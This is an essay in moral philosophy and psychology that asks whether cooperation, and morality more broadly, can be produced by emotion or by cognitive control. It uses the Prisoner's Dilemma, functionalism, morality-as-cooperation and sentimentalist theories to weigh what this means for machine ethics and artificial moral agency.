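# Can morality be realised by emotion or by cognitive control, and what would that mean for machine ethics?

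## Two routes to cooperation and the question they raise

Moral psychologists have long disagreed about how much moral judgment and action depend on emotion. Some people seem to cooperate because they feel drawn to it, while others seem to do so by deliberately holding back an inclination to exploit others. If both kinds of cooperation count as moral, morality may not depend on one psychological mechanism, and a machine with nothing like human emotions might behave morally too. This bears directly on machine ethics, which aims to get artificial systems to act morally. The reasoning borrows from an argument that philosophers of mind first made about pain in the 1960s.

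Suppose Ana and Ben each play a game for money against a stranger. In each of many rounds, a player can either cooperate or take advantage of the other. Ana and Ben both cooperate every time. Ana hardly considers cheating, because it feels wrong to cheat someone who has trusted her. Ben would happily take the extra money, but he has worked out that the stranger would retaliate and that he would lose more than he gained. Someone who saw only their moves could not tell which player had which motive.

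### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

Ana and Ben are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting (taking the selfish option) whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both serve a token sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure 100 times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists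 to understand.

Experimenters usually replace the prison terms with points or money. In *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, Nicole Player gives the values that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard: 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben cooperates** | Ben 3, stranger 3 | Ben 0, stranger 5 |
| **Ben defects** | Ben 5, stranger 0 | Ben 1, stranger 1 |

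Suppose they play only once. If the stranger cooperates, Ben gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the stranger defects, Ben gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Ben scores higher by defecting in both cases. The stranger can reason the same way, and two players who do so get 1 point each when they could have had 3. So Ben has no selfish reason to cooperate in a single round, but Ana's reason still applies.

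Repetition gives Ben a reason to cooperate. Say the stranger cooperates until Ben defects, and then answers each defection with one of his own in the next round. If Ben defects once and then returns to cooperating, he gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). Whether he comes out ahead depends on the probability *p* that there is a next round, which game theorists call the "shadow of the future". Over the two rounds, defecting once earns Ben 5 points on average and cooperating earns him 3 + 3*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is greater than 2/3. Defecting in every round earns him 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards, and steady cooperation beats that when *p* is above 1/2. When *p* is 2/3, the game lasts three rounds on average, so cooperation can be Ben's better choice even in a fairly short game.

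Repeated play gives selfish players a reason to cooperate only if they don't know which round is the last. If both know, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both have a selfish reason to defect. Neither then has any cooperation left to protect in the round before, so both have a reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players seldom follow it. Flood and Dresher's colleagues knew they were playing a hundred rounds, but they did not settle into constant defection.

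The stranger's policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move is called tit for tat. In the early 1980s Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another, and tit for tat scored highest. It won again in a second tournament, whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, answers a defection at once, goes back to cooperating when the other side does, and is simple and therefore easy to predict. Enthusiasm for tit for tat has since cooled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament, the closest of several to Axelrod's own design.

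No strategy does best against every possible opponent. This matters more for Ben than for Ana, because his cooperation depends on a guess about whom he is facing. Against a stranger who would cooperate no matter what, he would calculate that he does best by defecting in every round.

### Emotional bias and cognitive control

People can arrive at tit for tat through emotion or cognitive control. Rilling, Glenn and colleagues note in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, a brain-imaging study of psychopathic traits, that some players may return favours and punish defections because it feels appropriate, while others may do the same because they have calculated that it earns the most.

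An emotional bias is a fast affective pull towards one option that comes before calculation. It may favour cooperating, as Ana's does, or defecting. Cognitive control (which here has nothing to do with human control over AI) is the effortful regulation of behaviour to override a habitual or impulsive response in the service of a goal or rule. A British driver newly arrived in France uses it to keep to the right. Cooperation takes the emotional route when it comes mainly from emotional bias, and the control route when it comes mainly from cognitive control, whatever goal the control serves. Control has no built-in leaning towards good behaviour, and a person with a strong pull towards cooperating may need some of it to defect.

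Neuroscientists usually link emotional bias to two parts of the brain. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, seems to help people learn to avoid what has hurt them. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, seems to call up the feelings that guide a choice, and it also responds to rewards. Cognitive control is usually linked to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, which seems to override strong first responses. These associations are rough. For instance, researchers also connect the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with abstract reasoning, so activity there is not enough to show that someone is suppressing an impulse.

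A parallel debate about moral judgment, as distinct from moral behaviour, has run for decades. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg assumed that people reason their way to moral conclusions, and set out to grade their reasoning. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt described people who condemned a case of incest between siblings and kept to that judgment even after discovering that the details of the story ruled out every reason they had offered. He concluded that the judgment comes first and the reasons afterwards. Most researchers now hold a position between these two. According to *Morality and Cognitive Science* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people make many everyday judgments very quickly, but they can also reason their way to new ones when a case is hard or somebody presents them with a good argument.

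If that is right about judgment, people probably don't divide neatly into those who cooperate from emotion and those who cooperate through cognitive control. The same person may well take different routes on different occasions, so Ana and Ben are simplifications.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes how a judgment is produced from how good it is, and the same distinction applies to cooperation. People do simple arithmetic without conscious effort, and nobody thinks their answers are less rational because of it. Speed therefore doesn't make a process bad, and a slow, careful process can still serve a bad end.

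### Process and motive

Cooperation can be produced by emotion or by cognitive control. Its motive can be the player's own interest, or it can be the good of others or a moral rule. Describing Ana as the one who cares and Ben as the one who thinks confuses process with motive. The two can vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | For the player's own interest | For others, or for a moral rule |
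|---|---|---|
| **Emotional bias** | A player cooperates because the thought of an angry partner frightens her. | A player cooperates because cheating someone who trusts her feels wrong (Ana). |
| **Cognitive control** | *Calculated cooperation.* A player wants the 5 points, works out what retaliation would cost, and holds back (Ben). | *Principled control.* A player dislikes his partner and wants the 5 points, but he has promised to cooperate and makes himself keep the promise. |

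The frightened player acts on emotion but has no concern for her partner. The promise-keeper has no warm feeling to help him, so he relies on control, though not for his own benefit. Both are recognisable people, and anyone who equates emotion with kindness and control with selfishness cannot account for either.

The distinction matters most in the bottom row, because evidence that a person cooperated through control leaves the motive open. Rilling and colleagues consider two explanations for why people with little emotional pull towards cooperating might use control to cooperate anyway. These people may be putting the collective interest above their own, which would be principled control, or they may have reasoned that cooperation serves their own interest in the long run, which would be calculated cooperation. Both motives produce the same moves in a long game against a partner who retaliates.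 They should produce different moves in a single round with a stranger, where Ben no longer has a reason to cooperate but the promise-keeper still does.

The two columns are less distinct than they look in the table. Rilling and colleagues suggest that evolution has made cooperation rewarding, so that some people enjoy it immediately, apart from any money it brings. The best test of whether a player who cooperates for that enjoyment is acting in her own interest is probably what she is aiming at. If she enjoys cooperating because it benefits her partner, her pleasure follows from her concern for him. If she would instead take a pill that gave her the same pleasure, regardless of what happened to him, she is acting in her own interest and belongs in the left column.

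### One function, many mechanisms

In multiple realisation, mechanisms that differ in kind produce the same capacity or function. A mousetrap, for example, can be a spring-loaded bar, a cage with a one-way door or a sheet of glue. These have no working part in common, but each is a mousetrap because it catches mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits the example to the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor.

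Hilary Putnam had brought the idea into the philosophy of mind a few years earlier. He was arguing against the theory that every mental state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) pointed out that for this to be true of pain, every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, would have to share one such state, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. The theory covers all mental states, so it is false if even one of them, such as hunger, has a different chemistry in a person and an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a case exists, though he granted that evolution sometimes arrives at the same structure twice, as it did with the eyes of octopuses and mammals. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other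 states and what behaviour it leads to. Philosophers call this view functionalism.

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) made the same point about the sciences in general. People have paid one another with strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills and signed cheques. Economists can state laws of monetary exchange that cover all of these, although they share nothing that would interest a physicist. Fodor thought psychology was probably like economics in this way, and that automata might one day fit psychological descriptions without having any neurology. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of the computer command "copy", which runs on many kinds of hardware with no single physical process common to all of them.

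The same idea extends easily to morality, though the cases are not quite parallel. Putnam was comparing creatures with different physical make-ups, whereas Ana and Ben have the same sort of brain and differ in their psychological processes. That need not be a problem, since the philosopher Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that multiple realizability "might well begin at home", within one species or even one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes actual multiple realisation, in creatures that exist, from multiple realizability, which is a claim about what is possible. Good evidence about people would establish two mechanisms in human beings, but the claim that a machine could provide a third needs its own support. We would also need to know whether Ana and Ben share one capacity or only produce the same moves, and philosophers have proposed several tests for this.

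### From two kinds of people to a machine

Arvan, in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, describes machine ethics as the attempt to ensure that artificially intelligent machines act morally. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, investigates how to develop machines that can reason and act morally. For example, a care robot's owner might stop taking his medicine and not want his daughter to know. The robot's designers have to decide how it should weigh his health against his privacy, and they would like to know whether it can do this well without anything resembling sympathy.

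Whether the robot would be a moral agent is a separate question. A moral agent is a being whose acts can be judged right or wrong as its own and who, on many accounts, can be held responsible for them. A robot might make the right decision about the medicine every time and still not be the sort of thing that could properly be blamed if it made a mistake. The argument from human cooperation to machines therefore needs different premises to show that a robot could make the right decisions and to show that it would be a moral agent.

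1. Some people cooperate mainly by the emotional route, and others mainly by the control route.
2. Cooperation by either route can be moral behaviour.
3. Emotional bias and cognitive control are mechanisms that differ in kind.
4. So moral behaviour is multiply realised in human beings (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If moral behaviour is multiply realised in human beings, it requires only some mechanism that does the job, and that mechanism need not involve emotion.
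6. A machine without emotions could have a mechanism that does the job.
7. **So a machine without emotions could behave morally** (from 4, 5 and 6).
8. Anything that behaves morally through a mechanism of its own is a moral agent.
9. **So a machine without emotions could be a moral agent** (from 7 and 8, if the mechanism counts as the machine's own).

Premise 1 is a claim about people, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Premise 2 is hard to assess because the control route covers both Ben and the promise-keeper. Many people who would call the promise-keeper moral would call Ben merely prudent. These people would reject the premise if everyone on the control route turned out to be like Ben.

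Premise 5 is the largest step in the argument towards moral behaviour in machines. The word "mainly" in premise 1 allows for people on the control route to have emotions. Ben lacks Ana's scruples, but he wants the money and may well dread losing it. His case would show that people can cooperate without one particular emotional pull, but not that they can cooperate without any emotion. Someone who thinks that control always needs a feeling to set its goal will reject the argument at this step.

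Premise 8 is different because it gets no support from how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Arvan calls an artificial moral agent "inhuman" if it learns or executes moral rules without understanding them in anything like the way people do. A philosopher could accept that such a system behaves morally, and let it look after the man and his medicine, but deny that it understands enough to be held responsible for what it does.

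## The view that morality is whatever makes cooperation work

Some philosophers and psychologists think we should define morality by what it does. The psychologists Joshua Greene and Liane Young compare it with vehicles. Some vehicles have pedals, some have sails and some have nuclear reactors, but we call them all vehicles because they carry people and things. Greene and Young regard morality as a suite of mental mechanisms that also share a function, which is to let otherwise selfish individuals gain from cooperating. The suite includes empathy, but also favouritism towards one's own group, which hardly anyone would call a moral quality.

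This definition suits the argument from people to machines because it mentions neither emotions nor brains. Ana's scruples and the promise-keeper's self-control both make cooperation work, so both count as morality. It is less clear whether Ben's foresight counts. It lets him gain from cooperating, but he cooperates only out of selfishness, and Greene and Young have in mind goals that pure selfishness can't achieve.

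Greene and Young's evidence comes from neuroscience. People make moral judgments with brain systems they also use to value food and money, work out what others are thinking, imagine distant events and apply rules. Researchers have not found the "moral organ" that some once hoped for. This counts against the idea that morality has its own mechanism, but it is weaker evidence that morality has a single function. An arbitrary collection of activities would also lack a dedicated brain system, even if the activities had no function in common. Greene and Young acknowledge that their thesis is controversial, and it needs support from outside neuroscience.

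### Seven kinds of cooperation

Some of that support comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue for a theory they call morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human life. Earlier theories concentrated on helping relatives and returning favours. Curry and his co-authors used the theory of non-zero-sum games, in which all the players can gain at once, to draw up a longer list of types of cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs under one type, social exchange, so on this theory Ana and Ben's game covers only one part of morality.

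| Problem of cooperation | What people value | Societies where the survey found it (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Family values | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual advantage | Group loyalty | 44 |
| Social exchange | Reciprocity | 43 |
| Contests, for the stronger side | Bravery | 32 |
| Contests, for the weaker side | Respect for superiors | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 9 |
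| Disputes over possession | Property rights | 54 |

On this view, bravery and deference are also kinds of cooperation, though less obvious ones. Two rivals for the same food can each show how strong they are and let the weaker one back down, which leaves both better off than if they had fought.

To test the theory, Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages that presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such judgments, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance. Two of the researchers did the first round of coding, but a third coder who did not know the hypothesis then went through the relevant passages. Few of the judgments concerned fairness, partly because the researchers left out general praise for sharing, and the coders' agreement on it was poor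 until they discussed it. According to the University of Oxford's *About the Lab*, a follow-up study used software to code the records of another 196 societies and found further support for the theory.

The survey is good evidence that people almost everywhere approve of cooperation. It can't show that morality contains nothing else, because the coders looked only for the seven behaviours on the list. The psychologist Paul Bloom made this point in a published comment, noting that people also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues agreed that a moral rule with no connection to cooperation would count against their theory. They expect to find that rules about corpses protect public health and that many rules about sex are products or by-products of mechanisms for cooperating, but they haven't yet shown this.

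Morality-as-cooperation also differs from Greene and Young's view in what it predicts about the brain. Greene and Young expect general-purpose systems, whereas Curry and colleagues think that if morality is partly innate, each kind of cooperation probably has its own brain structures. This disagreement matters little for the argument about machines, because neither side makes the mechanism part of the definition of morality. Bloom objected that morality-as-cooperation doesn't address the roles of reason and emotion. Curry and colleagues replied that the theory describes what morality is for, and that predictions about mechanisms come afterwards.

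### Living by norms without feelings

If morality is whatever makes cooperation work, a machine can take part in it by having the abilities that cooperation requires. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the machine would have to foresee the results of its actions, assess the benefits and harms to itself and others, make commitments, and regulate its own behaviour to keep them. People could then negotiate with it over terms that both sides would observe, which Railton describes as something like social-contract reasoning. None of these abilities is a feeling. Railton grants that loyalty, guilt and forgiveness greatly help people live by shared norms, but he doesn't think a norm-governed life requires them.

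He points out that we already deal with agents of this kind. A corporation or a state has goals that may differ from those of its members, and it plans ahead, signs contracts and polices its own compliance without a unified consciousness or emotions. The comparison is not decisive, because people who can feel guilty or fear prison carry out every contract that a corporation honours, and the corporation may depend on those feelings. Still, a bank goes on owing money after everyone who signed for the loan has left, so the party bound by an agreement need not be the one that feels anything about it. Railton adds that living safely with such agents has taken a lot of institution-building, and that this work is unfinished.

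A machine would also need a way to take other people into account. Humans often do this by imagining themselves in someone else's position and feeling a little of what that person feels. Railton thinks a machine could instead infer other people's internal states from their behaviour and simulate how each of its options would affect them. It would then give their goals intrinsic weight in its decision, counting them for their own sake and not because satisfying them is useful to it. A care robot might work out that its owner is hiding a missed dose of medicine because he dreads a quarrel with his daughter, and count his wish for privacy as a reason in itself.

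Suppose a machine plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger, and adds to its own points the stranger's points multiplied by a weight *w*. If the stranger cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to the machine and defecting is worth 5, so it should cooperate when *w* is above 2/3. If the stranger defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so it should cooperate when *w* is above 1/4. A machine with a weight above 2/3 will therefore cooperate whatever it expects the stranger to do, even though there are no later rounds. Ben's weight is zero, so he needs the prospect of another round to have a reason to cooperate.

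Railton compares this with translation. A program can turn François Villon's line about the snows of yesteryear into good English without feeling nostalgia. The comparison is partly fair, but we judge a translation by the words on the page, and philosophers disagree about whether we should judge moral conduct the same way.

Railton defends building machines that give weight to others, rather than selfish ones that could take advantage of them, on the grounds that exploiters depend on trust that other people maintain. People with Machiavellian personalities can do well for themselves, but no known human community is made up mostly of people who play trust games as they do. Self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much sooner if they pooled their data than if each used its own to get ahead of the others. This gives someone designing a whole fleet a good reason to make the cars cooperative,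 but it gives a single car in a trusting fleet no selfish reason to share.

Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, is even more optimistic about morality without emotion. He argues that if thinking is a kind of computation, it can run on any suitable hardware, and so can moral thinking. He regards emotions as short-cut reactions that often lead people to behave badly, so agents without them might make better members of society. He makes an exception for pain. People born unable to feel it break bones without noticing, and they survive to adulthood only because their families watch them closely. Davenport concludes that a sophisticated machine would need something that does the job of pain, though it need not be biological.

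### Danielson's artificial players

The philosopher Peter Danielson had already tried to build very simple moral agents. David Gauthier had argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, and in *Artificial Morality* (1992) Danielson turned ideas like this into short computer programs that played against one another. The programs could check one another's principles before they moved. This makes cooperation possible even in a single round, because a program can make its cooperation depend on its partner's principles.

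Two of Danielson's players show what this achieves. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own, and defects against those that would cooperate anyway. With the usual prisoner's dilemma points, each scores 3 against its own kind and 1 against a program that always defects. Against a program that always cooperates, the conditional cooperator scores 3 and the reciprocal cooperator scores 5. Danielson concluded that reciprocal cooperation was the more rational policy.

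These programs have no feelings, yet they restrain themselves well enough to do better than two plain defectors would. If morality is whatever lets selfish individuals gain from cooperation, the reciprocal cooperator is very good at it. But it cheats, as Ben would, every partner too trusting to retaliate. Most people would think the conditional cooperator more decent, even though it earns less.

Other philosophers object that simulations like these leave out morality. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, discusses several versions of the objection. Bees, for instance, make sacrifices for one another but presumably aren't moral. Many different mechanisms can produce behaviour that merely looks moral, so a program that behaves like a moral person may only look moral. Volkov responds by defining morality partly by emotions, and emotions by what they do. On this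 approach, guilt is triggered by a person's own wrongdoing and makes them more likely to apologise or make amends. A program can have a state that works this way. Defenders of the functional view can therefore tighten their definition of morality without requiring feelings, but they then have to specify which internal functions matter as well as which behaviour.

### Mindless morality

So far the question has been whether a machine could behave morally. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that it could also be a moral agent, even if it has no mental states at all. They call this "mind-less morality". In their view a moral agent is any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil, and a system counts as an agent if it meets three criteria:

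- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** experience can change the rules by which the system changes its state.

Floridi and Sanders ask us to imagine two carers in a hospital, both of which meet the criteria. One kills a patient and the other cures her. One of the carers is human and the other is a machine, but an observer who sees only how they respond, decide and learn can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders think that if this observer would call the human carer a moral agent, he has no good reason not to call the machine one too.

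Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what the observer can see, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. Their example is a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. After a loss the operator removes beads for the moves that led to it, and after a win or a draw he adds some. Someone who sees only a series of games sees the machine change how it plays and eventually stop losing, so to them it is adaptive and therefore an agent. It is neither to someone who can see inside the boxes, because they see a fixed procedure for moving beads.

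This makes agency look oddly dependent on ignorance. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* develops this point from the designer's perspective, arguing that a machine controlled by a fixed table it can't alter isn't a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. A defender of Floridi and Sanders could answer that the same reasoning casts doubt on human moral agency. A scientist who could follow every neuron might also see only fixed rules, but we wouldn't conclude that humans aren't moral agents.

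Floridi and Sanders have to separate morality from responsibility to reach their conclusion. They accept that it makes no sense to scold a piece of software. A machine, on their account, can be the source of an evil act without deserving blame for it, and they say much the same about animals. Someone who thinks that a moral agent must be open to blame will feel that they are using the term for something else. Their account also leaves open what good and evil are. They treat an agent as good if all its actions stay within some threshold, which in software could be a number, but someone has to set that threshold. One candidate for setting it is what makes cooperation work, but gangs are a problem for this view because their members cooperate too.

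### Cartels, gangs and larger cooperation

In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the two players cooperate by refusing to confess. If they are guilty, their loyalty to each other obstructs justice. Similarly, each firm in a price-fixing cartel would gain by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if none does, so they have to trust one another, keep their word and punish cheats. Their customers pay higher prices as a result. A getaway car is as much a vehicle as an ambulance is, and if morality is likewise whatever makes cooperation work, a gang's loyalty is as moral as anyone else's.

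In reply, Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn cooperation only when it comes at the expense of some larger cooperation. Thieves who stand by one another while robbing a bank damage the much wider cooperation that banks and property depend on. An employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime gives up a smaller cooperation to support a larger one. The reply works well for cartels, since the customers and honest competitors far outnumber the conspirators and lose more than the conspirators gain.

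It works less well when the victims are few or powerless. A large majority might live comfortably by forcing a minority to work. If "larger" refers to the amount produced, the objection to forced labour depends on whether free workers would produce more. They might, but few people think slavery would have been acceptable if free workers had produced less. If "larger" refers to the number of people who benefit, an arrangement that includes the minority is better than one that leaves it out. That is the right answer, but it relies on the idea that everyone counts, and a group can cooperate successfully for centuries without accepting that idea.

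Curry and colleagues' account of harm illustrates the difficulty. They expect people to regard harm as bad when it damages cooperation, good when it serves cooperation (as punishment does), and neutral in some contests where one side can win only if the other loses, including some conflicts between groups. This may well be an accurate description of how people have often thought about outsiders, but it would be an alarming rule for a robot to follow.

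Functionalists can reply by distinguishing between describing morality and endorsing it. Volkov separates what a group takes to be morally significant from the norms that any moral agent would accept under the right conditions. The survey of 60 societies concerns morality in the first, descriptive sense. So a functionalist can say that the gang is using ordinary moral psychology and still acts wrongly. I think this is the most sensible reply, but it weakens the conclusion about machines. If "moral" is only descriptive, showing that a machine could behave morally means showing that it could do what human moral psychology does, in gangs as well as in hospitals. We would need a further standard to judge whether it would do the right thing.

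Davenport runs into the same problem when he proposes judging an act by whether it fits the group's moral norms. He also admires the suffragettes and Nelson Mandela, who broke their societies' rules and made those societies more inclusive. By his test, they were acting immorally until they won. To explain why they were right all along, he needs a standard of injustice that doesn't come from the group's existing norms.

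### Beings that cannot cooperate

Most people think it wrong to torture a hen, but if morality exists to make cooperation work, it is hard to see why, since a hen can't keep a promise or punish a cheat. Davenport argues that animals can belong to the group on the same terms as everyone else, and deserve its benefits as long as they act in accordance with its rules. Guide dogs and sheepdogs earn food and a loving home by playing their part. He says he looks after his laptop on a similar basis. This argument gives little protection to a guide dog too old to work, and none to a wild animal that never had a part to play. Some severely disabled people would be in the same position.

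Another reply is that concern for animals is a by-product, much as Curry and colleagues say of parts of sexual morality. Perhaps empathy evolved because it helped people to cooperate, and it responds to an animal's cries because they resemble a person's. Kindness to a hen could then count as moral even if it doesn't help anyone cooperate, because it comes from a mechanism that usually does. This plausibly explains why people care about animals, but not why someone who feels no such concern ought to.

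The by-product reply creates a problem for machines, because two mechanisms that do the same job can have different side effects. An engineer who copied only the function of human morality might build a machine that kept its agreements and shared fairly but did nothing to avoid cruelty to hens. A machine based on Railton's proposal could get round this by modelling what a hen is trying to get or avoid and giving that some weight. But the designers would have to decide to include hens, and the need for cooperation gives them no reason to.

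## The view that morality depends on emotion

Most people who saw someone torturing a hen would feel sick or angry, and would think it wrong without asking whether hens can cooperate. Moral sentimentalists think that feelings like these are the basis of morality. They can therefore explain more easily than functionalists why torturing the hen is wrong, but they have more difficulty explaining how a machine could be moral.

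The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) illustrates the idea with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A French handyman spends a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows and asks for nothing, though the work would normally cost more than 600 euros. The neighbour's wife cooks lunch for her husband and offers the handyman none. A few days later the neighbour suggests that they take a diving course together, for about 150 euros. The handyman says he would love to but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Readers tend to feel some dislike for the neighbour and to think he behaved badly. Sentimentalists believe that this judgement depends on the dislike.

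"Depends" can mean several things. The constitutive claim is that judging that someone did wrong consists, at least partly, in having a feeling about what they did. The developmental claim is that people could not have acquired the idea of wrongdoing without emotions. The motivational claim is that people need emotion to act on their moral judgments, or even to make decisions at all. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the claims have very different consequences for a machine.

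### Emotion as part of moral judgment

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reasoning alone can neither tell us what is right nor move us to do it. On his account, we approve of a person's character when thinking about it gives us a special kind of pleasure that doesn't depend on what we stand to gain. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) agrees that moral judgments consist of feelings of praise or blame. Blame takes the form of anger when someone harms another person or violates her rights, disgust at acts that people see as polluting the body, and contempt for offences against the community, such as vandalism.

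This would explain why it sounds odd to say that stealing is wrong while feeling completely indifferent to it. We would suspect the speaker of merely reporting what other people think. The view also has some experimental support. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt gave people a post-hypnotic suggestion to feel queasy whenever they came across a certain harmless word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they judged characters in a story more harshly when the story contained that word. Other experimenters got harsher judgments from people who were sitting at a dirty desk or had drunk something bitter.

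Prinz has used such findings to argue that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and that moral judgments must therefore consist of emotions. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) sets out the argument premise by premise, which makes it easier to see that the last step is weak. A perfect smoke alarm sounds if and only if there is smoke, but the sound doesn't consist of smoke. Emotions could likewise accompany every moral judgment because they cause it, or because it causes them.

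A feeling probably isn't sufficient for a moral judgment either. In *Metaethics and emotions research*, Jones (2006) argues that if the hypnotised participants learned that the hypnotist's suggestion fully explained their verdict, anyone who understood what "wrong" means would withdraw it. Jones concludes that genuine moral judgments have to respond to reasons, which a pang of disgust doesn't do.

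Rationalists go further and say that emotion often comes after the judgment. People care about morality, so they get angry once they have decided that someone has done wrong. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, argues that much of what looks like gut feeling is fast, unconscious reasoning. If a man kills a colleague by putting poison in her coffee, people condemn him much less if he mistook the poison for sugar. The death is just as upsetting, so their judgments must be sensitive to what he intended. *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?*, a review of the research, finds little evidence that emotions directly cause or constitute moral judgments. People reliably feel emotion only when the conduct affects themselves or someone they value, but they also condemn many wrongs done to strangers.

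Sentimentalists can answer the coffee case by saying that reasoning establishes whether the colleague meant to kill, and emotion then produces the moral judgement. Hume himself said that much reasoning often has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that apes get angry about much the same things that people condemn, which looks like a coincidence on the rationalist view. These replies show that sentimentalism is compatible with May's evidence, but they don't establish the constitutive claim, because a person could reason, judge and then get angry in the same circumstances.

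If the claim is true, the promise-keeper from the Prisoner's Dilemma can still be making a moral judgment. He has no warm feelings for his partner, but Prinz allows a moral belief to rest on a disposition to feel an emotion, and this man would presumably feel guilty if he broke his word. Without that disposition, he might still keep promises as a policy, but he would no longer think it wrong to break them. So on this view, using principled control to follow a moral rule requires some capacity for moral emotion. Ben's calculated cooperation doesn't require that capacity, because it doesn't depend on a moral judgment.

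On this view, a machine without emotions could not judge that anything was wrong, however it was built or trained. It might still handle the old man's medicine perfectly. So a machine could behave morally if that only means doing the right thing, but not if it also means judging the thing to be right. A functionalist could reply that a machine might have emotions if we define them by what they do, as Volkov defines guilt. Prinz can't easily accept this reply, because he calls emotions "somatic signals" (as quoted by May), and a program without a body has no bodily signals to register.

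### Emotion in moral development

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that children learn what is wrong with harming people through the distress they feel when they hurt someone. For example, a girl hits a boy and his crying upsets her. After a few such episodes, the thought of hitting someone is unpleasant. A child who felt nothing when the boy cried might learn only that teachers punish hitting.

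Blair was trying to explain how people come to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most children think that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teachers allowed it, but that hitting would be wrong whatever the teachers said. Psychopaths seemed bad at making this distinction. When Blair asked them why it was wrong to hit a child, some answered that it wasn't socially acceptable (Nerantzi, 2025, *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*).

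Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, argues that the distinction between moral and conventional rules depends on both a body of rules about what people may not do and an emotional response that gives some of those rules special force. Metapsychology's review of *Sentimental Rules*, the book in which Nichols developed the theory, explains that both parts are necessary. A child screaming at the dentist's upsets everyone in the waiting room, but no rule forbids dentistry, so nobody thinks the dentist is doing wrong. A dress code forbids pyjamas, but the sight of them upsets hardly anyone, so the rule remains a convention.

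If Nichols is right, other rules backed by strong feelings should also seem more than conventional. To test this, he asked people about disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting at the table. They distinguished these from ordinary breaches in the same ways they distinguish moral offences. This is good evidence that people tend to treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it is disgusting, but it is less clear that disgust is the cause. Spitting can spread disease and offend the other guests, so people may also have had these reasons in mind.

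Prinz objects that Blair's account relies too heavily on empathy. When adults punish a child for hitting, they may frighten her, shame her or make her afraid of losing their love. Any of these can teach her to feel bad about hitting, even if she has forgotten the boy she hit. This is a strong reply to the claim that moral development requires empathy, but it doesn't show that moral development can happen without emotion, because fear and shame are emotions too.

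Under the developmental claim, an adult on the control route who now feels very little can still know that cheating is wrong, provided that he once had the feelings through which he learned it. Someone who never had them would have learned morality as a kind of etiquette. He might obey every rule, but probably to protect his reputation, as Ben would.

The claim also leaves room for machines, because it concerns how people acquire a competence, not what the competence consists of. Most children learn to count on their fingers, but a calculator doesn't need fingers. A care robot's designers could mark some of its rules as binding regardless of what anyone in authority says. The robot would then call the man by his first name if his daughter told it to, but would refuse if she told it to hold him down and force the pills into his mouth. It would distinguish between the two rules as sharply as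 Nichols's participants would, even though it had never felt distress.

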